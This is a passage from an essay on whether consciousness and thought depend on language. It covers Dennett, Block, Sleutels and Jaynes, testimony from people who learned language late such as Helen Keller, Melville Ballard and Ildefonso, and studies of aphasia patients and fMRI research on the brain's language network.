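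The comparison with feet explains this distinction well, but it doesn't show how to classify experience. Everyone knows that babies have feet before they have a culture, but Block and Dennett disagree about whether babies have experiences before then.

### Dennett's answer

Dennett replies that Block has divided consciousness into parts that make no sense separately. He denies that there is any experience beyond access. For him, a content is conscious when it achieves "cerebral celebrity", meaning it lasts long enough and has enough influence to affect things like memory and behaviour. Block assumes that human brains make this possible by nature, but Dennett thinks the ability comes partly from culture.

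Dennett's example of a brain without this integration is a snake hunting a mouse. The snake strikes by sight or by sensing heat, follows the wounded mouse by smell, and finds its head by touch. A python holding a mouse in its coils still searches all around for it by smell, because it can't use what its body feels to guide the search. Dennett suggests that people gradually acquire the integration that snakes lack, with a lot of help from culture. He therefore doesn't think it obvious that there is anything it is like to be a python, an eight-month fetus, or a human being who grew up in complete isolation.

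The snake is good evidence that a nervous system can be poorly integrated, but not that language integrates ours. A dog has no language, yet it connects hearing with sight when it hears its owner's car and runs to the window to look. Even if words do connect more of the human brain, Dennett would still have to explain why anyone would need them to feel a toothache.

Dennett also corrected something he had written for effect in 1986, that nobody can have consciousness without the concept of consciousness. He now said that consciousness depends on a whole family of concepts, which need not include the concept of consciousness. He and Block both think that a self is something like a federation of smaller parts. On the sophisticated kind of self-consciousness, Dennett agreed that it is banal to say people need culture to *think* of themselves as a federation, but he claimed that they need culture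 to *become* one.

### Sleutels's Greek zombies

Jan Sleutels thinks Block offers an intuition in place of an argument. *Greek Zombies* (2006) points out how often Block relies on words such as "obvious" and "ridiculous". Sleutels shares the intuition but doesn't trust it. He is trying to show only that, for all anyone knows, people with substantially different minds could have lived in historical times, not that Jaynes got his history right.

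He takes Jaynes's "consciousness" to be close to access, because mind-space is where people hold contents in order to reason about them. If consciousness in this sense is a cultural product, people presumably needed concepts to create it. But on many theories, having the concept of a cow means being able to reason that a cow is an animal and gives milk, which already requires access. People who were not yet conscious would then have had no concepts to create it with.

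Sleutels avoids this problem by distinguishing two kinds of concept. *A-concepts* are the ordinary kind that people reason with. A *B-concept* of a cow is only a disposition to respond in the same way to cows, pictures of cows and stone figures of cows. A bicameral herdsman with B-concepts might talk about his cows, but he could not explain, question or doubt what he said.

That makes Jaynes's theory consistent, though not very likely. Hammurabi's laws, which date from well before 1400 BC, set different penalties for different circumstances. It is hard to see how people could have written or applied them if they couldn't reason about what the words meant. Sleutels also admits that his Greek zombies might have had phenomenal consciousness all along, though he is sceptical because he doesn't see how anyone could establish it.

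### Can a concept help to make the thing it is a concept of?

Block's comparison with gravity assumes that consciousness existed before anyone had a concept of it. Dennett replies that some things, such as money and baseball, didn't exist until people had concepts of them. He says the same of morality. In his view, a lion that kills a wildebeest does nothing wrong, because there is no right or wrong in a lion's world.

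A toothache seems to be more like gravity. It hurts a toddler who has no concept of pain, and no agreement among other people could make it stop. Reflective self-consciousness is a better candidate for Dennett's list. A man who thinks that he wasted his youth needs the concept of youth and some idea that his life could have gone differently. These concepts are part of the thought, so he could not have had the thought before he had the concepts.

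Sleutels suggests that even a biological feature could depend on culture, as diseases do. Air travel, sanitation and medicine have influenced how disease-causing viruses and bacteria evolve. But people caught influenza before anyone had a concept of it, and an aeroplane can only spread a virus that already exists. The analogy is another example of culture influencing something without creating it.

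### How much of Jaynes's theory survives

Jaynes didn't fully heed the warning in his own flashlight comparison when he came to language. He observed that every word we use for a mental event is a metaphor or analogy drawn from the physical world, and took this as a sign that such metaphors had created the conscious mind. But his sample consisted of descriptions of the mind, and all descriptions contain words, so to that extent he inferred that language was the source of consciousness because it appeared in every example.

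Jaynes went beyond ubiquity by proposing a mechanism and looking for a time when consciousness was absent. Bicameral people would be a case for Mill's method of difference, since they supposedly had language but no metaphors for the mind and no consciousness. But when a poem contains few words for inner life, Jaynes treats this as evidence that its poets lacked both the metaphors and consciousness, so the two absences were bound to coincide. Signs of reflection that don't depend on this vocabulary, such as elaborate deceptions, appear in periods when he says people weren't conscious.

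Jaynes also seems to have claimed more than his theory could explain. In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Block reports that the philosopher W. V. Quine once asked Jaynes what it was like to be a person before consciousness, and that Jaynes said it was no different from being a table or a chair. Block heard this from Quine, so the story is second-hand. But Jaynes did open his 1983 lecture by asking how mere matter could give rise to rich inner experience, and his account of metaphor doesn't explain why a burnt hand hurts.

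If "consciousness" means reflective self-consciousness, a more modest claim survives: learning to talk about the mind as a space helped people survey their own memories and plans. This claim is substantive because it could be false. Children may, for example, be able to imagine themselves at next week's party before they know any words for the mind, in which case they don't need the words to do it. The claim doesn't depend on Jaynes's hallucinated gods or his Bronze Age date for the origin of consciousness. Nor does it mean that people reflect only in words, since Jaynes allowed that they also narratize in images, bodily feelings and music. He suggested studying how children learn to be conscious, which would test this claim better than the *Iliad* does.

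## People who learned a language late and described life before it

Jaynes suggested studying how children learn to be conscious, but young children can't describe life without words, and hardly anyone remembers it later. A few people learn their first language late enough to remember some of their life before it. The best known is the American writer Helen Keller. An illness destroyed her sight and hearing when she was 19 months old, and she was nearly seven when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand in March 1887.

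Keller's *The World I Live In* (1908) seems to support the theory that consciousness comes from language. Before her teacher came, she writes, "I did not know that I am." She describes having no will or intellect and no sense of past, present or future. She says she began to think when she learned the meaning of "I" and "me", and "then consciousness first existed for me."

But in the same chapter she writes that she had a mind that caused her to feel anger, satisfaction and desire. When she wanted ice cream, she had a delicious taste on her tongue and felt the turning of the freezer in her hand. She disliked getting wet, so when she smelled rain she ran to shut the window. When Sullivan taught her finger movements, she felt keen delight at using them to get what she wanted more easily.

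Keller calls this period an "unconscious, yet conscious time of nothingness", which is a contradiction only if "conscious" has a single meaning. She denies having reflective self-consciousness, because she did not think of herself as someone with a past and a future. She also denies higher-order monitoring, saying that she did not know that she knew anything and never compared one mental state with another. But she reports anger and the taste of ice cream, which are experiences, so she affirms phenomenal consciousness. Her account is less clear about access consciousness. She says she had no power of thought, and compares her shutting the window to an animal taking shelter. Yet she also made a sign to let her mother know she wanted ice cream, so her desire was available to guide her actions.

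### Keller's earlier account

Five years before, Keller, in *The Story of My Life* (1903), had described the same childhood rather differently.

| The years before her teacher came, as Keller described them in 1908 | The same years, as she described them in 1903 |
|---|---|
| She never planned or chose anything | She locked her mother in the pantry for three hours and laughed as she felt the pounding on the door |
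| She felt no joy | Hunting for guinea-fowl eggs was one of her greatest delights |
| She gave her doll eyes because she was imitating other people | She gave her doll eyes because she had a "bright idea" |
| She did not know that she existed | She knew she was different from other people, who talked with their mouths instead of using signs |

The most telling example is a doll that Keller's aunt made her out of towels on a train journey when Keller was about six. It had no face. The missing eyes bothered Keller, and she pointed them out to everyone, but nobody could think what to do. She climbed down from her seat, found her aunt's cape, pulled off two large beads and indicated that she wanted her aunt to sew them on. Her aunt checked by raising Keller's hand to her own eyes, and Keller nodded. She can hardly have been imitating anyone, because nobody else had thought of using the beads.

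The egg hunts also show some foresight. Keller never let her companion, the cook's daughter, carry the eggs home, and explained with emphatic signs that the girl might fall and break them. An essay in Nautilus concludes from the 1903 book that Keller's intellect was wide awake before she learned the word "water".

The two books partly agree. In 1903 Keller already wrote that her illness had plunged her into the unconsciousness of a newborn baby, and she wondered whether a wordless sensation could be called a thought. She also said she first felt repentance when she tried to put together a doll she had smashed, on the day she understood that everything has a name. But if the episodes with the pantry and the beads happened roughly as she described them, she had a will and an intellect, despite what she said in 1908.

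The 1903 book describes another episode, from some time after Keller had begun to learn language. She was stringing beads in a pattern and stopped to work out where she had gone wrong. Sullivan touched Keller's forehead and spelled "think". Keller says she knew in a flash that this was the name of the process going on in her head. By her own account, she was already thinking when she learned the word, so the word didn't start the thinking, though it may have helped her monitor it.

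### How far to trust her

Keller had some experience of language before Sullivan taught her. She could hear until she fell ill at 19 months, and her family told her that she could say "How d'ye" at six months. After her illness she kept making the sound "wah-wah" for water until she learned to spell the word. She had therefore never completely lost the word "water," which Sullivan used at the pump when she finally made her understand language.

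*The Genesis of Ideas in the Blind Deaf Mute*, an article from 1883, found no authentic case of anyone born both deaf and blind who had reached a high level of intellectual development. It took this as overwhelming evidence for the importance of unconscious memories from the first two years of life. But its examples included a woman in a workhouse and a girl who burned to death at about nine, so poverty and neglect may explain the lack of development as much as the missing memories do.

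Keller also invented signs. She nodded for "yes", pushed for "go", and mimed slicing and buttering when she wanted bread. Researchers call such gestures *home signs*, and hers may have served some of the functions of a language.

Time may also have altered Keller's memories, since she published her denial 21 years after Sullivan arrived. She warned in the same chapter that people's impressions change without their noticing, so an adult can be wrong about what her own childhood was like. She had made the same point in 1903, writing that "the woman paints the child's experiences in her own fantasy."

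Keller drew some of her description of life before language from books. To convey how blank it was, she quotes lines about "vacancy absorbing space" from Byron's poem *The Prisoner of Chillon*, in which a man in a dungeon goes numb after his brother dies. She explains her awakening as the opening of two faculties, freedom and rationality, which is a doctrine of Emanuel Swedenborg, the eighteenth-century mystic whose religion she had adopted. She had also mistaken borrowed material for her own invention before. At eleven she wrote "The Frost King", a story that turned out to resemble a published one that someone had read to her, though she could not remember hearing it.

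These problems affect some of her claims more than others. Other people could see that she was angry when she kicked her nurse, and she says that the pantry incident convinced her parents to find a teacher. Her claim about whether she knew that she existed is the weaker part of her testimony, because nobody else could observe this and it depends entirely on her memory and the ideas she used to interpret that memory.

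### Two deaf men who wondered about the world

Other late learners remembered thinking a great deal before they had a language. The psychologist William James quoted one of them, Melville Ballard, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Ballard lost his hearing in infancy and later taught at the National College for the deaf in Washington. Before he started school at nearly eleven, he and his family communicated by pantomime, mostly about daily life at home.

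Ballard's father often took him along on business trips, and he recalled enjoying the scenery. On one of these rides, when he was eight or nine, he began to ask himself how the world came into being. He already knew that children came from parents and plants from seeds, so he wondered where the first man, animal and plant had come from. Passing a very large old tree stump, he asked himself whether the first man could have risen out of it. He dismissed the idea as absurd, since the stump was only the remains of a tree that had itself grown from the ground. The question of origins eventually frightened him so much that he gave it up, though he kept coming back to it.

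James thought this showed that thought without language is perfectly possible. He also rejected the view that knowing something requires knowing that one knows it, comparing it to the claim that nobody can dream without dreaming that they dream. If he was right, Keller could have known a good deal in the years when, as she put it, she did not know that she knew anything.

In 1892 James published the recollections of a second deaf man, Theophilus d'Estrella, who became a teacher in California. As a boy, d'Estrella had seen other boys throwing and catching burning balls of yarn. He decided that a great strong man behind the hills must throw the sun up every morning and catch it every evening. The French psychologist Théodule Ribot reports in *The General Ideas of Infants and Deaf-Mutes* that d'Estrella had been stealing small sums from a merchant's till when he took a gold coin by accident.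 He didn't know what it was worth, but he felt that he had stolen too much. He got rid of it and never stole again.

Neither man grew up in complete isolation. Ballard's mother had once pointed solemnly at the sky to tell him about a being up there, and he had repeatedly asked her whether it was the sun, the moon or a star. That exchange may have partly prompted his question about the origin of the world. Keller came to religious questions at around ten, after relatives had introduced her to words such as "God" and "Mother Nature", according to The New York Review of Books. Gestures could also be badly misleading. Ribot mentions a deaf man whose family had tried to explain by signs that the Bible was a revelation from an all-powerful God in heaven. The man concluded that very strong workmen had printed it in heaven.

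### Wittgenstein's question

In section 342 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wants to ask Ballard whether he is sure he has correctly translated his wordless thought into words. Wittgenstein calls such recollections a strange phenomenon of memory and says he doesn't know what we can conclude from them about the man's past, though he doesn't accuse Ballard of misremembering.

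Suppose Ballard, at eight, looked at the stump, pictured a man climbing out of it, then pictured a sapling, and felt puzzled. As an adult, he might describe this as wondering whether the first man came out of a stump. His memories of the pictures and the puzzlement could be accurate even if he added the word "first" later. It is hard to say what in a series of pictures would make "the first man" a better translation than "a man". Ballard's knowledge of parents and children supports "the first man" a little, because he could have thought back from each child to its parents. The questions he asked his mother would be better evidence, but nobody wrote them down at the time.

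James himself had given a reason for this doubt, ten pages after quoting Ballard. He wrote that memory can seldom reproduce a thought accurately, and that the best way to preserve one is to repeat the sentence that expressed it. A wordless thought has no such sentence, so he believed introspection could not recover it.

Wittgenstein's question applies to Keller too. Her sentence "I did not know that I am", like "How came the world into being?", is an adult's description of a wordless past. Failing to remember a thought is also different from remembering that one never had it. As evidence that she had no thoughts, Keller offers what she calls tactual memory, recalling that she never wrinkled her forehead in the act of thinking, but many people think without doing so. Sullivan also touched Keller's forehead when spelling "think", so Keller may have learned from that lesson where to look for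 the thinking she believed had been missing.

So it would be inconsistent to reject Ballard's testimony because nobody can check the translation and then rely on Keller's denial that she had a self. Simpler reports are easier to trust. Keller had to translate very little to say that she was angry, and the people around her had independent evidence that she was. The same goes for Ballard's fear of thunder, which made him look up at the sky. Wittgenstein's question is a serious objection to precise claims about what someone thought, or didn't think, without words, but it gives much less reason to doubt that they felt something.

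### Ildefonso

Keller and Ballard learned a language as children, but the man Susan Schaller calls Ildefonso was 27. Schaller, a sign language interpreter, met him in a class for deaf adults in California. He had been born deaf, had never learned to sign and didn't know that sound existed. Schaller says he watched people's mouths and thought he was stupid, because everyone else seemed able to work out what the movements meant just by looking.

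When she signed to Ildefonso, he copied her. After days of this, she stopped addressing him and taught an imaginary student in an empty chair, then changed seats and played the student. She mimed stroking a cat, made the sign for "cat" and wrote the word on the board, over and over. Eventually he sat up rigid, started pointing at things around the room for her to name, and then put his head on the table and sobbed.

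He did learn sign language, and Schaller has often asked him what his life was like before. He calls it the dark time. Neuroanthropology's *Life without language* recounts from an interview with her that he usually answers by letting his mouth drop open and acting stupid, and asks why anyone would want to know. He also told Schaller that he now thinks differently and can't remember how he used to think.

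This sounds like Keller's blank, but Ildefonso had supported himself for years. He had herded animals, begged and worked for money, and he communicated in mime with friends who also had no language. Neuroanthropology points out that his difficulties don't fit a simple theory of what language does for thought. He understood how a macho man was supposed to behave, an elaborate social performance, but not why border police kept arresting him. He could see both the behavior and the arrests, but the arrests were due to a law that nobody had been able to tell him about.

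If Schaller is right that he thought he was stupid, he was already comparing himself with other people, which is close to reflective self-consciousness. But she is reporting what he conveyed after he learned to sign, so Wittgenstein's question applies here too. He may have been reluctant to talk because he was ashamed rather than because he remembered nothing.

### What people without a full language can and can't do

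Ildefonso is an extreme case of *language deprivation*, which means growing up without enough access to any language. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom don't know how to sign when the child is born. Researchers have tested deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up with language deprivation, so the evidence doesn't have to come from people's memories.

Deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another until special schools opened in the late 1970s. The first pupils combined their home signs into a simple shared language, and younger children who joined them later made it richer. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Pyers and Senghas compared adults from the first group with teenagers from the second, about ten people in each. They counted how often participants used signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. They also asked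 them to choose the right ending for picture stories in which, for example, someone moves a boy's toy while he is out of the room. To choose correctly, a person has to understand that the boy will look where he *believes* the toy is.

The teenagers did better than the adults, who used few signs for mental states and generally failed the test, although they had about ten more years of experience with other people. Pyers and Senghas tested them again two years later. Adults who had learned more signs for mental states since then had also improved on the test. Because these were the same people, differences in their childhoods can't explain the improvement. But someone who learns such signs also has more conversations about what people think, and the study doesn't show whether the signs or the conversations made the difference.

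Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested adults who had only home signs, in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding in the Absence of Linguistic Input*. These adults did as well as the comparison groups at working out what another person could see, and on a test about an out-of-date photograph, which shows an object where it was before someone moved it. They did worse only when reasoning about an out-of-date belief. A general difficulty with tests would have lowered their scores on the photograph test too.

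Studies of number have found a similar pattern. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number Without a Language Model*, tested four adult home signers who had jobs, used money and lived among people who could count. The home signers held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, but with more than three things they often got the number slightly wrong. They made the same kind of mistake when asked to lay out as many objects as they saw in front of them. Flaherty and Senghas (2011) tested 30 deaf and ten hearing Nicaraguans and found that people needed a memorised sequence of number symbols to keep track of exact quantities. The sequence didn't have to be conventional, and people could still learn it as adults.

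These are good examples of developmental dependence. People seem to need a learned system of symbols to acquire exact numbers above three, and they probably need language, or the conversation it makes possible, to become good at reasoning about false beliefs. People deprived of language usually also get less schooling and conversation, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the lack of grammar and vocabulary itself.

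But a home signer who can't tell seven tomatoes from eight still sees the tomatoes. The false-belief results would bear on experience only if experience required an understanding of minds, as Carruthers thinks it does. He could reply that passing the test requires more of that understanding than experience does. Otherwise he would have to say that the Nicaraguan adults who failed the test felt nothing until they learned new signs.

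### Why a blank is not evidence that there was no experience

Nobody can remember having had no experience, because there would have been nothing to remember. A witness can report at most a gap in memory. Ildefonso would have the same gap whether he had experienced nothing before he was 27 or had experienced a great deal and could no longer recall it, so the gap would be almost no evidence for one over the other. People with medial temporal lobe damage also have gaps like this, for experiences they did have.

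Keller remembered the taste of ice cream, and Ballard remembered his delight on the rides. If these memories are even roughly accurate, both had experiences before they learned a conventional language, which counts against the claim that nobody can feel anything without first learning one. Someone could reply that Keller could hear until she was 19 months old and that Ballard may have heard a few words before he went deaf, but this doesn't apply to Ildefonso, who had never heard a word.

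Even if home signs and mime count as language, people make them up because they want something and need another person to understand. Keller says she began to make hers when she "felt the need of some communication with others", so on her account the feeling came before the signs. Her memory may be wrong, and testing the claim more directly means studying infants and animals, who can't describe their experience afterwards. Non-speaking autistic people who later learn to write or type can describe their earlier lives, but many of them understood speech all along.

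## People who lost language, and brain scans of thinking without it

People who grow up without a full language usually also miss much schooling and conversation, but adults who lose language have already had both. A person with *global aphasia*, usually the result of a large stroke in the left half of the brain, can hardly produce or understand language in any form. If thinking consisted of silent sentences, such a person should hardly be able to think. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly wrote, in a line quoted by The New York Times (2024), that a severe deficit of language will mean a severe deficit of thought.

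*Language and thought are not the same thing* (Fedorenko and Varley, 2016) reports that people with global aphasia can still add and subtract, solve logic problems, think about another person's thoughts and find their way around.

### How to test someone who can't follow instructions

An examiner can't ask someone with global aphasia what follows from two premises, so the examiner begins the task and lets the person work out what it is. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, used lists of numbers on paper. A patient might see that 5, 7 turns into 7, 5, 7, then have to write what 8, 6, 3 turns into. If the rule is to copy the last number to the front, the answer is 3, 8, 6, 3. If the rule is to mirror the list around its first number, the answer is 3, 6, 8, 6, 3. The patient writes a guess, finds out whether it is right and gets another list, until they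 have four right answers in a row. The task needs hardly any words, but the patient has to form a hypothesis and drop it if it fails.

Beliefs are harder to ask about without words. Ian Apperly and colleagues made films in which someone hides an object in one of two boxes, and the patient has to find it. A woman looks into the boxes and later marks one as a clue. In some films, a man swaps the boxes while she is out of the room, so she marks the wrong one. A patient who understands that she has a false belief will point to the other box.

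The examiner also has to find out how much language the patient has left. A good test uses sentences that still make sense when the nouns change places, such as "The man killed the lion". A patient who understands each word but not the grammar can't tell whether the sentence matches a picture of a dead man or a picture of a dead lion.

### Three men who could calculate

In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had extensive damage to the left side of the brain.

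| Language test | Score expected from guessing | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a spoken word to a picture (66 items) | 16.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Name a picture aloud (60 items) | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Match a spoken reversible sentence to a picture (100 items) | 50 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Judge whether a written sentence is grammatical (40 items) | 20 | 26 | 35 | 21 |

The three men could not tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", but they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59. They also solved problems with brackets, such as 20 − (5 + 3), where someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 18 instead of 12. In another task, which Varley and colleagues explained to them partly with gestures, they had to write a number between 1 and 2, then a bigger one that was still smaller than 2, and so on, ten times. Varley and colleagues conclude that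 all three men retained all the basic procedures of calculation.

The table also shows that the men still understood many single words, and S.O. recognised most ungrammatical sentences. Their arithmetic therefore shows that people can calculate without being able to use grammar, but not that they can do it without words. Still, the men don't seem to have relied on number words to calculate. When S.O. labelled piles of counters, he wrote the right digit every time but the right word only 14% of the time. P.R. could say how many counters there were only by counting aloud from one, so he had no word for an empty table. S.O. had also been a university professor with advanced mathematics, so he had more skill to draw on than most patients.

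S.A. took part in research for more than three decades. Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that he could also reason about causes and about what other people believe. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2006) describes another patient, P.H., who had lost the grammar of sentences like "She thinks that the keys are in the drawer". Some psychologists believe children need this construction to understand false beliefs. P.H. was almost perfect on tests of what someone falsely believes, and also succeeded on questions about what one person thinks another believes.

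Kean and colleagues gave the task with number lists to S.A., by then 78, and G.S., a 50-year-old man. S.A. found 19 rules out of 25 and G.S. found 39 out of 40, about as many as healthy people their age. On a standard test in which a person chooses the missing piece of a pattern, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above the average for their ages. G.S. also drew diagrams of some of the rules, so he could show them to other people as well as apply them.

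### Finding the language network in one person's brain

These men might have learned to reason in some unusual way after losing language. Brain scans of healthy speakers can help rule this out. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which show roughly where the brain is more active.

To find a person's language network, researchers scan their brain while they read sentences and lists of nonwords. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, used 12-word sentences on topics such as earthquake waves, and nonwords such as "gowled" and "chovying". Reading either involves seeing letters and recognising how they would sound, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The areas that respond more to the sentences make up that person's language network.

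Researchers locate the language network separately in each person because its exact position varies from brain to brain, and areas with other functions lie right beside it. If they averaged the scans, one person's language area might overlap with another's reasoning area, and a single region would seem to handle both. Gao and colleagues scanned 52 people, varying what they did with the sentences, from pressing a button to answering questions about the content. The comparison identified the same areas each time.

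Researchers can then see what these areas do while the same person thinks about something else. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review many such studies and report that the language network is largely inactive during arithmetic, formal logic, reading computer code and thinking about other people's minds. People reading code rely mainly on the *multiple demand network*, areas on both sides of the brain that respond to many kinds of difficult task, even though code, like language, has words and a syntax. Thinking about what someone else believes activates a third network.

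In Kean and colleagues' scans of healthy people, the language network responded only slightly more when they had to discover a rule for number lists than when they just had to apply one. The difference between its responses to sentences and nonwords was more than four times as large. The researchers also asked people to judge verbal arguments. An easy one might be: "If the box is heavy, it isn't empty. The box is heavy. So it isn't empty." A harder one might start with the same sentence but continue: "The box is empty. So it isn't heavy." The language network responded strongly to both, as it would to any sentences, but no more strongly to the harder argument.

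That comparison shows only that the *extra* reasoning in the harder argument didn't use the network, because any reasoning the two arguments share cancels out. Patients with severe aphasia can't take this test because they can't read the arguments, and Kean and colleagues acknowledge that someone still needs to devise a purely deductive test without words.

At least one wordless task does activate the language network. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes people judging whether the events in drawings were plausible, such as a jester entertaining a king (plausible) or a king entertaining a jester (implausible). The network was active during this task, yet people with global aphasia could still do it. Someone who had seen only the scans might have concluded that language was the source of the judgement.

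### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Fedorenko and colleagues argue that language is not necessary for any form of thought that anyone has tested. The patients show that people can think without language, and the scans show that ordinary speakers mostly don't use it for these tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues also think the evidence from patients contradicts Carruthers's suggestion that people use sentences to combine information from separate mental faculties.

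Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that language is not sufficient for thought. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, often have an intellectual disability but speak fluently. Some people with brain damage reason poorly although their language seems intact. The researchers also mention Down syndrome, but it is a weaker example because many people with it have marked difficulty with grammar.

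Their remaining argument is that languages are well designed for communication. Common words tend to be short, and words that belong together tend to appear close together, which makes sentences easier to say and understand. Many words are ambiguous, which saves effort when the context makes the meaning clear but would be odd in a code for private thought. This supports the view that communication shaped language, but it doesn't show that people can't also think in it.

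Fedorenko and colleagues limit their main claim to the kinds of thinking that researchers have tested, and accept that language may make some tasks easier. *Language and Thought* (2025) develops this intermediate position, that language might make some inferences much easier without being necessary for any of them.

### When reasoning fails along with language

Patients like S.A. are rare, and many people with aphasia do reason badly. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, studied 60 people who had had a stroke in the left half of the brain, 37 of whom had aphasia. They arranged pictures to tell a story, which takes a good deal of reasoning. They also looked for the missing part of a drawing, such as a number missing from a keypad, which takes less.

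People with aphasia averaged 35% on the stories, and the others averaged 61%. On the missing parts, the averages were 49% and 69%, but this difference was not statistically significant after Baldo and colleagues accounted for the size of the brain damage and other factors. People who understood speech better also did better on the stories, while skill at naming objects made no clear difference, so it is less likely that people failed because they had trouble producing an answer.

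Baldo and colleagues gave another group of 81 stroke patients a card-sorting test. The patient has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the examiner keeps changing the rule without warning. Patients whose comprehension and speech were both badly impaired had particular trouble. Nearly everyone sorted by at least one rule, so they had understood the task. Baldo and colleagues suggest that inner speech normally helps with such problems. Someone might think "not colour any more, try shape", and could easily lose track without those words.

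Kean and colleagues reply that the language network lies close to areas needed for other kinds of thinking, so a large stroke will often damage both. If a patient then has trouble with both language and another kind of thinking, this doesn't show that either depends on the other. Baldo and colleagues did allow for the size of the damage, but two strokes of the same size can destroy different areas.

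Baldo and colleagues' own figures also suggest a modest link. The correlation between comprehension and the story test was 0.27, so differences in comprehension account for about 7% of the differences in scores. Five of the 37 people with aphasia scored as significantly impaired on the story test, but seven did on the missing-parts test, which was supposed to need less reasoning.

Number may be a less clear-cut case. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, found that exact number skills were strongly related to language after brain damage. The three men who could still calculate show that these skills can survive the loss of language, but not how often they do. If most people with aphasia also struggle with sums, language may help considerably with arithmetic even though it isn't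 necessary.

### Children who never develop language

Baldo and colleagues also tested a deaf woman they call Chelsea, who had no access to language until she was 32 and learned only a little after that. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but badly on tasks that required reasoning. Her results raise the possibility that people need language to learn to reason, even if adults can then reason without it.

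The philosopher and linguist Wolfram Hinzen has defended a strong theory of this kind, the "Un-Cartesian" thesis, which *Grammatical Class Effects Across Impaired Child and Adult Populations* quotes with approval. On this theory, language is the mechanism that generates specifically human thought, and communication is only one of its uses. Hinzen and his co-workers think aphasia is a poor test because a stroke rarely removes language entirely and never removes its effects on the person's earlier development. They look instead at autistic children who have reached school age without developing language.

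In *Brain function in language and associated networks*, Montaña-Valverde, Linke, Hinzen and colleagues (2026) call these children non-verbal and stress that this is different from *non-speaking*. An autistic person who can't speak but writes or signs has a language. A non-speaking person who types independently can therefore describe life without speech, but not life without language. Messages typed while a helper holds the person's hand or arm don't count as that person's testimony, because controlled tests of this method have repeatedly found that the helper was producing the words.

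Montaña-Valverde and colleagues scanned nine non- or minimally verbal autistic children at rest, under sedation, and compared them with eight other children who were awake. Activity in the autistic children's speech and language areas was less closely coordinated, as was activity in areas important for memory and emotion. To check whether the sedative caused this, the researchers examined scans of adults with and without the same drug and did not find the same pattern. Hinzen's theory predicts that children without language will also have trouble with tasks that contain no words, and the autistic children's average non-verbal IQ was 64, compared with 110 for the other group.

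But it is hard to say what caused what. The condition that kept these children from developing language may also have affected their memory and reasoning directly. Or they may have failed to learn language because they had trouble forming categories and understanding pictures. Fedorenko and colleagues point to deaf children who had little or no access to language for years. Such children often fall behind but can still learn mathematics and work out chains of cause and effect. Because their brains were presumably capable of language, these children are a better test of what lacking language does by itself.

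One of the nine children understood about as many words as a typical 15-month-old but had a non-verbal IQ of 85, the highest in the group. Another understood as many words as a four-year-old and scored 79. With so few children, this proves little, but their non-verbal ability clearly didn't rise and fall with their vocabulary.

None of this suggests that the children lack experience. Five of the eight children with a recorded result made eye contact the first time someone called their name. The researchers also watched for signs that a child was unwilling to take part, which would make little sense if the child couldn't mind taking part. Even if Hinzen is right about human thought, a child without language may still be frightened by a scanner.

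### Could language be there after all?

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, argue that researchers have been looking for language in too few places. They say the usual way of finding the language network is circular, because researchers define the network by its response to sentences, then use the same areas to show that it specialises in language. They add that averaging over many words and constructions hides activity that occurs elsewhere for only some of them. Drijvers and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that a language network cut out of the brain and kept alive in a vat would still understand a text.

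Probably nobody does, but Fedorenko and colleagues don't need to. They accept that understanding a story also takes memory and knowledge of the world. Researchers can also avoid much of the circularity by using one set of scans to find the network and another to measure its response, as Kean and colleagues did. The patients matter most because their test scores don't depend on anyone's map of the brain. Wherever grammar is located, S.A. could no longer use it to understand a sentence. If every area that contributes to understanding a story counts as part of language, any thought will involve "language areas", because people can talk about anything they think about.

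*Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (Hino, Umejima and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence against the separation of language and thought. The researchers scanned 18 native users of Japanese Sign Language as they solved picture puzzles. In some puzzles, participants had to find the missing scene in a story, and in others the missing piece of a picture. The story puzzles produced more activity than the others in areas on both sides of the brain, including parts of the left frontal lobe that were also active when the participants understood signed stories.

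Hino and colleagues assumed that the story puzzles require components of language, such as propositions. But understanding a story, whether pictured or signed, also requires knowledge of what people want and what usually happens next, which could explain the overlap. Even if the participants silently described the scenes to themselves, someone without language might still have been able to solve the puzzles, as happened with the drawings of the jester and the king.

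Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, makes an objection that no such experiment could answer. Following Chomsky, he distinguishes *competence*, a person's internal knowledge of language, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge. A reading test can miss a good command of language in someone who can't read. Similarly, he argues, S.A. might have kept the knowledge that structures his thoughts and lost only the ability to use it on sentences. Watumull also dismisses the objection that some people report no inner voice, because the voice may be there without their hearing it.

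The comparison with reading works because people who can't read can still talk, which shows that they have language. For S.A., the evidence of a hidden competence would have to be that he can think, and this assumes the theory in dispute. Watumull also uses "language" broadly, to mean a general capacity for combining symbols that also produces music and mathematics. He calls it "effectively a 'language of thought'". Fedorenko and colleagues mean words and grammar, which people learn from others. S.A. may well have kept a language in Watumull's sense. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, even argues that aphasia supports Fodor's theory, since people who have lost their public language must be thinking in something else.

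### What it is like to lose language

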